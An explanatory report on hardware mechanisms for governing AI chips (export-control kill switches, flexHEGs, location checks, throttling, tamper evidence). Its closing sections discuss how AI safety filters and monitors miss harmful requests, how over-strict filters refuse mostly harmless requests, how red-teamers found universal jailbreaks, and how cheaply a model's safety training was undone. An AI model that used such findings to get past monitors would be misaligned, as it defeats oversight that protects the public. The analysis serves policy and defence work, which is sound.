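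One compromise is to let owners refuse to report but not lie. For example, PC owners can generally switch the TPM off. Schoen worried that a powerful company could put so much pressure on owners to report that they had little real choice. When a regulator is checking an AI developer, that pressure may be the whole purpose. The case for an override is therefore much stronger for a personal laptop than for a data centre whose owner could harm other people. Even for a data centre, somebody has to set limits, outside the chip, on which reports a government may demand.

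### The Clipper chip

The US government had already tried to put a rule of its own into silicon. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had a unique key, and two government bodies each held half of it. Police with legal authority to listen to a call could obtain both halves.

The chip attached to each call a block of data containing the call's encryption key in a form that the government could recover. The receiving chip checked the block and refused to decrypt the call without a valid one. But the checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average.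 The other party's chip would then accept the call, and the government could not recover its key.

That was slow for a telephone call, and a longer checksum would have fixed it in later chips. The larger problem was that hardly anyone wanted the product. The programme was voluntary, so buyers could choose encryption without government access, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a chip whose keys the US government held. By 1996 the programme was effectively over. A rule built into a chip binds only the people who use that chip, so its effect depends on how easily they can get a different one.

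### The Chip Security Act and the kill switch

The Clipper chip is the main historical example in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 post by Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber. Nvidia points out that its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and argues that a built-in way to disable them would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. It rejects the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because that feature is optional and the user controls it. It likens a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

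Clipper supports this argument less directly than Nvidia suggests. The flaw Blaze found let users evade the government's access, but it did not let criminals listen to other people's calls. The concern about a single point of failure is stronger, since a thief who stole the credentials for a kill switch could disable a huge number of chips at once. A thief with a chip maker's firmware signing key could already produce harmful updates, but customers would have to install them, whereas a remote switch would work without any action by customers.

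Nvidia was objecting to the Chip Security Act, or at least to one reading of it. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* reproduces a press report that the bill, introduced in May 2025, left open the possibility of remote kill switches. A later version, which Huizenga (2026) proposed for the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, largely addresses that concern. Nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing (restricting where a chip will work) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

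This wording is narrower than a ban, because the law would not order the Secretary to require such mechanisms but would leave the Secretary's other powers over exports unchanged. The same text provides for yearly reviews, beginning two years after the law takes effect, that could lead to stronger requirements. The stronger requirements would apply when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so a chip that stayed with its first foreign owner could keep its original mechanism. The text also allows the Secretary to waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much.

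The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Nvidia and its competitor AMD were still seeking changes in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which cites Politico. In November the Trump administration had discussed the bill with lawmakers but had not endorsed it (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). Eastland reports that the bill had changed little by early December, when congressional leaders cleared it for the defence package that Congress had yet to pass.

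By then Nvidia had moved closer to the bill's supporters. Its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, can't disable processors. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that installing it was originally optional, which made it nearly useless against smugglers. Nvidia is making the tool compulsory for some foreign cloud companies and will inspect shipments in person, but it has not announced any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. These are conditions of doing business with Nvidia, so they work only if customers want more chips or support.

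China objects to the same power from the buyer's side. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 to explain whether the H20, a processor made for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. A press report reposted in aggregoctt's *Nvidia warns of disaster* quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied it.

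Even if Nvidia's denial is true, it covers only the chips as they are now. Nvidia, an American company, signs their firmware, and in 2016 an American court ordered another company to sign software against its will. A Chinese customer could refuse all updates, but would then miss security fixes. Nvidia can't remove this suspicion with a promise, because the customer worries about what somebody might compel Nvidia to do later.

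### Rules that need several signatures

Petrie and colleagues designed their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, partly for parties who distrust each other this much. The guarantee processor beside each AI chip would accept a change to the rules only if enough named parties had approved it. Depending on the configuration, the chip's owner alone or a group of states could set the rules. Petrie and Aarne add that different kinds of update could require different approvals, and that an update could change the conditions for accepting later ones.

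This would have helped in some of the earlier cases, because a court in one country could compel one signature but probably not the others, and a thief would need several keys. But the parties may not agree. If five states control the rules and any four can approve a change, two states can block any change. The effect of a deadlock then depends on what the chips do in the meantime.

| If the parties do not agree | What happens to the chips | Who gains by refusing |
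|---|---|---|
| Chips need a regular update to keep working | They all stop at the deadline | A state that relies on them less than its rivals do |
| The old rules continue | They keep working, with any known flaws | A state that the old rules suit |
| The rules expire | They work without limits | A state that never wanted the limits |

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless it receives an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This would keep security repairs current and stop owners from avoiding new rules by disconnecting their chips. But it would also let two of the five states shut down every chip in the system by withholding their signatures. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely and destroy the chips.

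The parties could reduce the damage by lengthening the interval, which is programmable, or by letting security updates reset the deadline even while they argue about the rules. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules. Under such a rule, a hospital's image analysis might continue through a dispute while large training runs stopped. The exemption would have to be narrow enough that nobody could disguise a forbidden training run as permitted work.

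The need for emergency repairs, by contrast, is a reason to require fewer signatures. Suppose each of the five parties has a 90 per cent chance of reviewing and signing a sound repair within two days, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Chance of a repair within two days |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% |

The real chances would be lower in a crisis, because states already in dispute are unlikely to decide independently. Every party also learns about the flaw during the review, before the chips are safe from it. A state could delay signing and use the time to attack its rivals' data centres. If the repair is itself faulty, rollback protection prevents a return to the previous version, so the parties have to approve another new version.

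Requiring fewer signatures in emergencies would be faster, but somebody could then pass off a change of rule as a repair. The guarantee processor can't determine the purpose of new code, just as an HSM can't determine why someone wants a signature. But if the rules sit in a separate file that repair software has no permission to alter, the processor could accept three signatures for a repair and require four for a new rule. This works only if the repair doesn't touch the code that reads and applies the rules, and a serious flaw might well be in that code. An emergency version could also expire after 30 days unless four parties confirmed it, although that would create another deadline and give the parties another chance to block the repair.

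The list of approvers needs protection as well. If four of the five states can change the conditions for future updates, they can remove the fifth. Requiring all five to agree on changes to the list would prevent this, but it would also let any one state block changes permanently, even if only because its government had collapsed or lost its key.

Requiring several parties to sign the guarantee processor's software doesn't remove the chip maker's power over the accelerator next to it, because the maker alone would still sign the accelerator's firmware. Nvidia, or a government that could compel it, might therefore get round a rule without asking any of the five signatories. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design addresses this by routing the accelerator's data through the guarantee processor, so that the checks don't depend on trusting what happens inside the accelerator.

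## What has been proposed for AI chips, and how far is it from working?

Petrie and Aarne use the name "interlock" for the component that an accelerator's data must pass through. It is one of the three parts of a flexHEG, along with the guarantee processor that applies the rules and the secure enclosure around everything. An accelerator seen on its own mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, whether it is training a model or answering a customer's question. The traffic between accelerators shows how their work fits together, so a device that reads it can check claims about the whole job.

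Petrie and Aarne published a design and a research plan in April 2025, not a working device. The one prototype they mention measures a chip's power use. Other proposals would give an AI chip just one new function, such as counting its operations, requiring a licence, checking its location or slowing it down. Location checks have come furthest, with Nvidia's tracking tool already in use.

### The three parts of a flexHEG

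An interlock can read, encrypt or block the data going into and out of the accelerator. The closer it is to the accelerator's arithmetic, the more data it can read and the faster it has to work. On Nvidia's H100, about 3,000 gigabytes a second pass between the chip and its memory. NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring GPUs, carries 900 gigabytes a second, and PCIe, the connection that leads to the wider network, carries 128.

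Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for an outside team to start. Data centres can replace it without redesigning the accelerator, and Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between virtual machines. But the data that the 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's newer racks send each other over NVLink doesn't pass through the network card. The card would also have to read the GPUs' memory over PCIe, and a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

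The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer with its own clock, random number generator and signing key. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, the developer declares each operation as the accelerator performs it, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample to check that the results match. Repeating one operation in 192 would take about as much computing power as one of the 192 units that do the arithmetic on a Blackwell GPU. An owner who falsified a single result would almost certainly go undetected, but the chance of falsifying 1,000 results without being caught would be about 0.5 per cent (191/192 to the power of 1,000).

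Rival states would all have to trust this processor. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design so that inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and accept any result that at least two of them agree on.

The secure enclosure stops the owner from bypassing the other two parts. If outsiders only want to check claims about past work, the enclosure only has to make tampering leave traces. To enforce a rule even against an owner who openly breaks an agreement, it has to disable the accelerator before the owner can defeat the rule. Erasing the keys, as an HSM does, may not be enough, since an accelerator can do arithmetic without them. Petrie and Aarne suggest destroying the accelerator's circuits with a surge from charged capacitors, or closing thousands of tiny one-way switches inside the chip.

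Most of these ideas come from older devices, but each would have to do something new.

| Part of the design | Precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Casing with sensors that erases keys | HSMs such as the IBM 4758 | Much more heat; disabling the chip as well as erasing its keys |
| Signed firmware and rollback protection | Secure boot | Approval from several parties who distrust each other |
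| Statements signed with a key inside the device | TPM attestation | Claims about a job spread over thousands of chips, not just the software that one computer started |
| Interlock on the data path | Apple's encryption engine beside the flash storage | Checking the work as well as encrypting the data |

### The cost of encryption

Data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption, or the owner could read or alter it in transit. Encryption also lets the guarantee processor control which other chips can use the data, because only chips with the right key can decrypt it. A rule could limit the size of a cluster this way.

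Petrie and Aarne make a rough estimate of how much work this would take. AES-256, a standard encryption method, puts each byte through 14 rounds of about four operations, which they round to 50 operations in all. Proving that nobody has altered the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so the share of its computing power that encryption would need is

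bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Traffic encrypted | Bandwidth | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

(The formula they print for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but their result of 0.5 per cent is right for 128 gigabytes a second.)

They guess that developers would normally accept an overhead of 1 or 2 per cent, about 5 per cent if a regulation required it and 20 per cent with strong political support. By that standard, encrypting NVLink traffic seems acceptable under a regulation, but developers would be much less likely to accept encrypting all memory traffic. Specialised circuits could encrypt data more efficiently than the GPU's general arithmetic units, and the H100 already has such circuits for PCIe.

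The estimate leaves out communication delays, which caused most of the slowdown when Asad and Grunseid trained models in Nvidia's protected mode. The arithmetic is probably the smaller part of the overhead.

### Counting operations

Governments have used the number of operations in a training run as a rough measure of how capable the resulting model will be. A developer with its own data centre could get round a limit on operations by claiming that 80 per cent of its chips were serving customers when all of them were training one model, or by presenting one long run as several short ones. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose keeping the count of operations attached to the data as it moves.

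Each interlock keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with the number of operations each chip has performed. It sends this list ahead of any data. The receiving interlock adds new chips to its own list and, for chips already there, keeps the higher of the two counts.

The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. Chip A then performs another 500.

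| Step | List held by the latest chip | Total from the list | Total from a single running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A works | A: 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives the result and works | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| A works again | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | 3,500 | 5,500 |

With a single count, chip A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and so count that 2,000 twice, because B's total already includes it. The list would take up only about 30 megabytes even for a million chips, little compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange.

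A developer could still try to hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model outside the system and bringing it back as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring an auditor to confirm where large amounts of incoming data came from, or else delaying the data. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ operations and its results had to wait three months before re-entering, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs, and the nine waits between them would add 27 months (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits, or 30 months). A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop a developer from secretly combining simultaneous runs, because chips training one model need to exchange results constantly.

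All of this depends on an accurate count of operations from each chip. The H100 already has such counters, but engineers built them to find faults, and firmware can access them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, considers them the cheapest starting point and the weakest option against a dishonest owner.

Even a perfect count of operations would become a worse measure of capability over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Ansari also cites an estimate that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it originally. A chip can enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations exactly, but somebody has to keep reviewing whether that limit is still right.

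### Licences that run out

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes using licences to limit how much work a chip can do. Each licence is a signed file that allows a certain amount of work, and a meter on the chip tracks how much has been used. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner installs another. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can transfer the file to it by any route.

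The checks resemble secure boot. The chip stores the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can change, so it can reject forged licences. Each licence names one chip, so the owner can't use it on others. Licences also carry increasing serial numbers. As with rollback protection for software, the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it accepted, so an old licence can't be reused.

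Intel already sells something similar, called Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock extra functions on processors they own. It shows that licensed hardware can work commercially, but customers who stand to lose only an optional extra have much less reason to attack a chip than those who could lose the whole machine.

How a chip's licence measures use affects how an owner might cheat. O'Gara and colleagues report a proposal by Petrie to count clock cycles, which are easy to track and hard to falsify. At 1.41 billion cycles a second, the speed of Nvidia's older A100, a licence for 90 days of continuous use would cover about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ cycles. An owner who secretly left the chip idle half the time could make the licence last 180 days and delay a new rule by three months. A licence tied to the calendar avoids this but needs a secure clock that keeps running when the power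 is off.

Petrie would spread the enforcement across the chip. Up to 10,000 small security blocks would each check the licence and control some piece of essential circuitry, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and all 10,000 together would take up about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this transistor limit is too tight once designers add protection against side channels and fault injection. Doubling the size of each block would still use only 1 per cent of the chip, so space is a smaller problem than the blocks' exposure, as they would have no common casing to protect them.

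### Locating a chip by its reply time

A location check relies on signals being unable to travel faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of reply time allows for at most 150 kilometres between the server and the chip.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A reply after 40 milliseconds would only show that the chip is within 6,000 kilometres, which rules out very little. Signals travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and rarely take the shortest path, so the check needs servers fairly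 close to the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The chip must also sign quickly. The TPMs that Parno studied were too slow for timing to expose his cuckoo attack.

An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but a regulator can treat any chip that fails to prove its location as suspect. Making a chip seem closer is harder. Some methods estimate distance from the reply time using typical internet speeds, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner with a faster private line could beat those estimates, though not the limit set by the speed of light. A more serious attack is to extract the chip's private key and give it to a machine in Malaysia, which could then reply in place of a chip in Shanghai. The method's security therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key from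 its owner.

Researchers have demonstrated the approach on H100s, according to Transformer. Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Before the release, an official said the tool would use the GPU's confidential computing features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The tool is now in real use, but Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips in total, and O'Gara and colleagues give the same figure for a single leading training cluster.

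The tool doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled stock by itself, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. On the day Nvidia announced its new requirements, the server maker Gigabyte said machines with Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia. If a smuggler leaves the software off, the missing reply is useful evidence only if someone has a list of chips that should reply and investigates those that don't.

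Accounts differ on whether chipmakers can meet the Chip Security Act's requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Infobae also cites a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found signal-based checks were the cheapest of the methods the bill allows.

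Even a correct location doesn't reveal who is using the chip, since a customer in China could rent it over the internet. Nvidia says it is separately applying new US rules on remote access.

### Slowing a chip down

Stopping a chip completely also stops any harmless work it is doing. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and their colleagues at Princeton (2026) look for ways to slow a language model while leaving other programs mostly alone. They tested their designs on a simulated A100 but have not made a chip.

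The four circuits all restrict access to memory. Three act on the L2 cache, which holds recently used data for the whole GPU, and the fourth acts on the small memory inside each GPU core. The table gives the loss of speed at the strictest setting, which leaves the model an eighth of the normal resource or, in the second row, imposes an eightfold delay. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

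| What the circuit restricts | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Speed of the L2 cache's response | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Number of replies the L2 cache sends | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to memory inside each core | 63% | 17% | None |

Ma and Forzani summarise the size of each circuit as fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, although two slightly exceed that. Even those two are tiny on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The circuits are small because they reuse established designs, such as one that Intel uses to divide cache space between programs.

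The slowest circuit needed about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect, or roughly 57 millionths of a second on an A100. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, a thousand times too long for the clock speed it states.) Six ordinary GPU programs, including graphics and scientific ones, generally slowed down much less than the language model. One scientific program was an exception because it also relied heavily on the memory inside each core.

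An 80 per cent loss of speed means a job takes five times as long. This could give people time to investigate a misbehaving AI system. It would do less to restrain a company or state with enough spare chips to run the job on five times as many. Ma and Forzani argue that a model could not recover much speed by rewriting its own software, because the programs they tested already adapt well to limited memory. That is plausible, but they did not test it against a model or programmer trying to get round the limit.

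Ma and Forzani also assume that something trustworthy decides when to slow the chip. They suggest either a detector on the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour or a signed command from an outside authority, and leave the design of both to others. The detector would need advances in understanding how models work. A command is easier to build, but the chip's owner can block it by unplugging a cable. Combining the circuit with a licence would be safer against the owner, because the chip would slow down unless it received a new permission.

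### Heat, repairs and replacement

The casing may be harder to build than the electronics inside it. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale in 2025 with the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. They still thought a state could probably get into the best existing enclosures. These devices are cryptographic modules, and their casings would have to cope with far more heat if adapted to an AI chip such as Nvidia's B200, which gives off up to 1,200 watts.

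If the protective layer goes between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it goes around the cooling equipment too, air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the casing could pass its heat to a second loop outside. They offer these as ideas to develop and don't report testing them.

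AI chips also break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, almost nine times a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians need to open enclosures to reach faulty parts, and anyone who opens one has a chance to tamper with it.

A larger enclosure is easier to design, because it can fit around a standard tray or rack, but it needs repairs more often. If each GPU had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, an enclosure around 72 GPUs would have a 52 per cent chance of containing at least one that failed that month. Manufacturers could include spare GPUs and leave the failed ones inside. This works better in Nvidia's racks, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's grid-shaped networks, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between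 its neighbours.

False alarms would do more damage than they do in an HSM. An HSM's owner can restore an erased key from a backup, but an accelerator destroyed by its casing would have to be replaced. If 100,000 casings, with one accelerator in each, had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm per year, they would destroy about 100 working accelerators annually, or about 7,200 if each casing held 72.

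Then the new chips have to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. If work started in January 2027, the older chips would stop being useful at the frontier between late 2030 and late 2034.

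The second stage is this short only because the supply of computing power is growing so fast. The total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At that rate, today's chips would make up about a tenth of the total after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9 years. If growth slowed, they would stay important for longer.

Adding parts to existing accelerators could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think an independent project costing $10 million to $100 million might be ready to deploy in two to four years if the parts are easy to integrate. Their estimates for the components total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding final integration. That is a modest research programme, so the larger obstacle is getting chip makers and data centre operators to cooperate.

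Software can be developed even faster. In 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing signed records of how a model was trained, using the trusted execution environments in existing processors. A developer can use these records to prove that it followed a rule in one training run, but they don't stop the developer from doing another run without them.

### Twenty mechanisms, four ratings

Ansari's paper, dated April 2026, compares these ideas with measures that need no new hardware. It sorts 20 mechanisms into four groups by how close they are to working. "Deployable" mechanisms exist as a product or working prototype, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms in the third group are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built. Some mechanisms appear more than once because their easy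 and hard versions have different ratings.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable | Cloud billing records; recognising training by cooperative customers; coarse power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud customers; export controls; reporting of large training runs; restrictions on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term | Recognising disguised training; power monitoring specific to AI; customer identity checks; location by signal delay; chip registry | Attestation with commercial TEEs | Limits on cluster size outside the chip; full controls on chip production |
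| Needs research | Operation counting on the chip; tamper-resistant location hardware | Attestation of AI workloads; proof of training; flexHEG claims; attestation that resists states | Off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Networking limits inside the chip; political acceptance of remote disabling |

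The ratings are one researcher's judgement from published work, and some are already out of date. Ansari considered attestation of AI workloads immature partly because, according to sources from 2025 or earlier, Nvidia's protected mode did not support several GPUs at once. Asad and Grunseid have since run that mode on eight GPUs in one server, although training across many servers remains a problem. Location checks based on signal delay have also moved from near-term towards deployed. Ansari reported in April that there was no working prototype of on-chip operation counting.

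### Evidence of tampering instead of perfect protection

Ansari argues that hardware that enforces rules on AI doesn't need to be tamper-proof. He divides opponents into companies, well-funded groups that are not states, and states. For the first two, breaking the protection only has to cost more than obeying the rule. A state's laboratory could probably defeat any one chip, but altering thousands by hand would be impractical, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in a similar way, using inspections, records and surveillance instead of containers that nobody can open.

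Inspecting a small sample of chips can reveal large-scale tampering. Suppose a state has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. If inspectors examine 300 at random and recognise any tampering they see, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. With such inspections, the enclosure may not need a battery or a way to destroy the chip. Leaving these out makes it simpler and keeps it from ruining an accelerator by accident.

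If the state alters only ten chips out of 100,000, the chance of finding one with the same sample falls to about 3 per cent. O'Gara and colleagues describe a case where so few might be enough. If a rule limits how many accelerators can work together, a small number of compromised ones could secretly pass training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate. To enforce that rule, inspectors would have to examine nearly every chip or look for the hidden traffic instead.

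Seals can also fail. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that people could apparently defeat, and recommend using several kinds of seal together with cameras. Inspectors also need permission to enter, which a state openly breaking the agreement would refuse. Only an enclosure that disables the chip would then still enforce the rule.

Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat through supply-chain sabotage than through attacks on individual chips. A backdoor added during design or manufacture would be in every chip of a production run, and inspecting the seals would not reveal it.

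## Can a chip enforce a limit on what a model says or does?

A chip can enforce a rule only if it can measure whether somebody has broken it. It can count operations and clock cycles, read its own memory, record the traffic that passes through it and check signatures. These measurements let it check rules such as "at most 10²⁶ operations" and "only signed weights". Somebody first has to translate a rule such as "do not help anyone make a weapon" into something the chip can measure, and the translation may be wrong.

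### From measurements to meaning

Someone who asks a model which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed may want to avoid the mixture or to poison someone with it. The question and answer may be the same either way, and if they are, the chip does the same arithmetic and reads the same data from memory. The difference lies in what the person does next, which no sensor in a data centre can record.

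| Rule | What the device checks | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10²⁶ operations in a training run | A counter against a fixed number | Whether 10²⁶ is the right number |
| Only approved models may run | A hash of the weights and a signature | Which models to approve |
| No help with weapons | No single quantity | What counts as help in each conversation |

A model's behaviour can also change a great deal with hardly any computation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. A chip that counts operations would barely register so little computation. A hash check would detect that the weights had changed, but it couldn't distinguish this change from one that only improved the model's spelling.

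Even identifying the type of work a chip is doing involves some guessing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work, and power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Distinguishing a harmful conversation from a harmless one is much harder, because both are the same type of work.

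A chip can, however, run a program that reads the conversation and estimates whether it is harmful.

### A filter in protected hardware

AI companies already use such programs, called classifiers, to filter requests and replies. A user can't normally tell whether a company runs the filter it advertises. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that it does, using a TEE.

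The developer puts an open-source filter into a small program that handles all input to and output from an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. The TEE measures only this program, so the agent can stay secret. For each reply, the TEE signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the request and reply, and anyone with the source code can check them.

Jin and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who changed a line of the filter, altered the signed statement or replaced the reply. The check detected every attempt. Running in the TEE made the filters and the agent 25 to 38 per cent slower, and each signed statement took another tenth of a second.

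The proof covered only part of the filter, though. In the experiments, the neural network that judged the messages, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside company's servers, and the protected program called it over the internet. Users could verify that the program made the call, but they had to trust the outside service to run the right network.

The network also missed 46 per cent of the unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of the examples it flagged were safe. The hardware would sign an equally valid proof for any unsafe message the network missed. Because the filter is open-source, a dishonest developer can also test harmful replies on a private copy until one gets through. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as "proof-of-safety".

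### How many mistakes a filter can make

Face ID makes mistakes, but it allows only five failed matches, so random strangers have a total chance of about 5 in 1,000,000 of unlocking the device. A filter on a public AI service has no comparable limit on attempts. The company can ban an account, but the attacker can open another, and other attackers are trying at the same time. A filter that missed one in a million harmful requests would miss about ten out of 10 million.

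Published figures for real filters are much worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes monitors that check conversations about biology and cybersecurity and can block a reply while the model is still writing it. In tests, they caught 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6 per cent of the cybersecurity ones.

| Check | Share missed or wrongly accepted | Attempts | Expected mistakes |
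|---|---|---|---|
| Face match against random strangers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.000005 |
| Filter with the same error rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 million | 10 |
| OpenAI's biology monitors | 5.2% | 10 million | 520,000 |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity monitors | 19.4% | 10 million | 1,940,000 |

The last two rows are not forecasts, because OpenAI made the test deliberately hard, with many borderline cases, and also trains the model itself to refuse harmful requests. But even if the monitors did 100 times better on real traffic, they would still miss thousands of requests in 10 million.

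False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for the AI company Anthropic on a month of real traffic to one of its Claude models. The filter would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests. If a service received 100 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, a filter with that refusal rate would refuse 50,000. Even if it caught all 1,000 harmful requests, 98 per cent of its refusals would be of harmless ones. Lowering the filter's threshold would catch more harmful requests but also refuse more harmless ones.

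### Attackers who choose their requests

An average miss rate also applies only to typical requests, and attackers look for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. OpenAI's main defence against this is that serious harm usually takes several steps, so the monitors get several chances. Those chances aren't independent, because wording that works once will probably work again. If they were independent, and an attack needed five successes, monitors that caught 80.6 per cent of attempts at each step would let through only about one attack in 3,600.

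OpenAI therefore concentrates on finding universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. It had more information about the monitors than a real attacker would have. OpenAI worked to close the gaps the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

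Anthropic's filter did better in the company's own tests. People paid to attack it made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues count a weakness as serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One in 198,000 is the rate at which testers found a new weakness, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's miss rates. The successful tester needed about 30 hours, but anyone who learned the method could have repeated it much faster, as with the secret key shared by every early Xbox.

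A filter is easy to update, unlike an Xbox. OpenAI used automated search to find one universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10 per cent of test tasks, and on none after further changes. A filter permanently built into silicon could not be updated. Hardware could instead require the latest filter signed by some authority, but that authority would then decide what the model may say.

### Reading the model from inside

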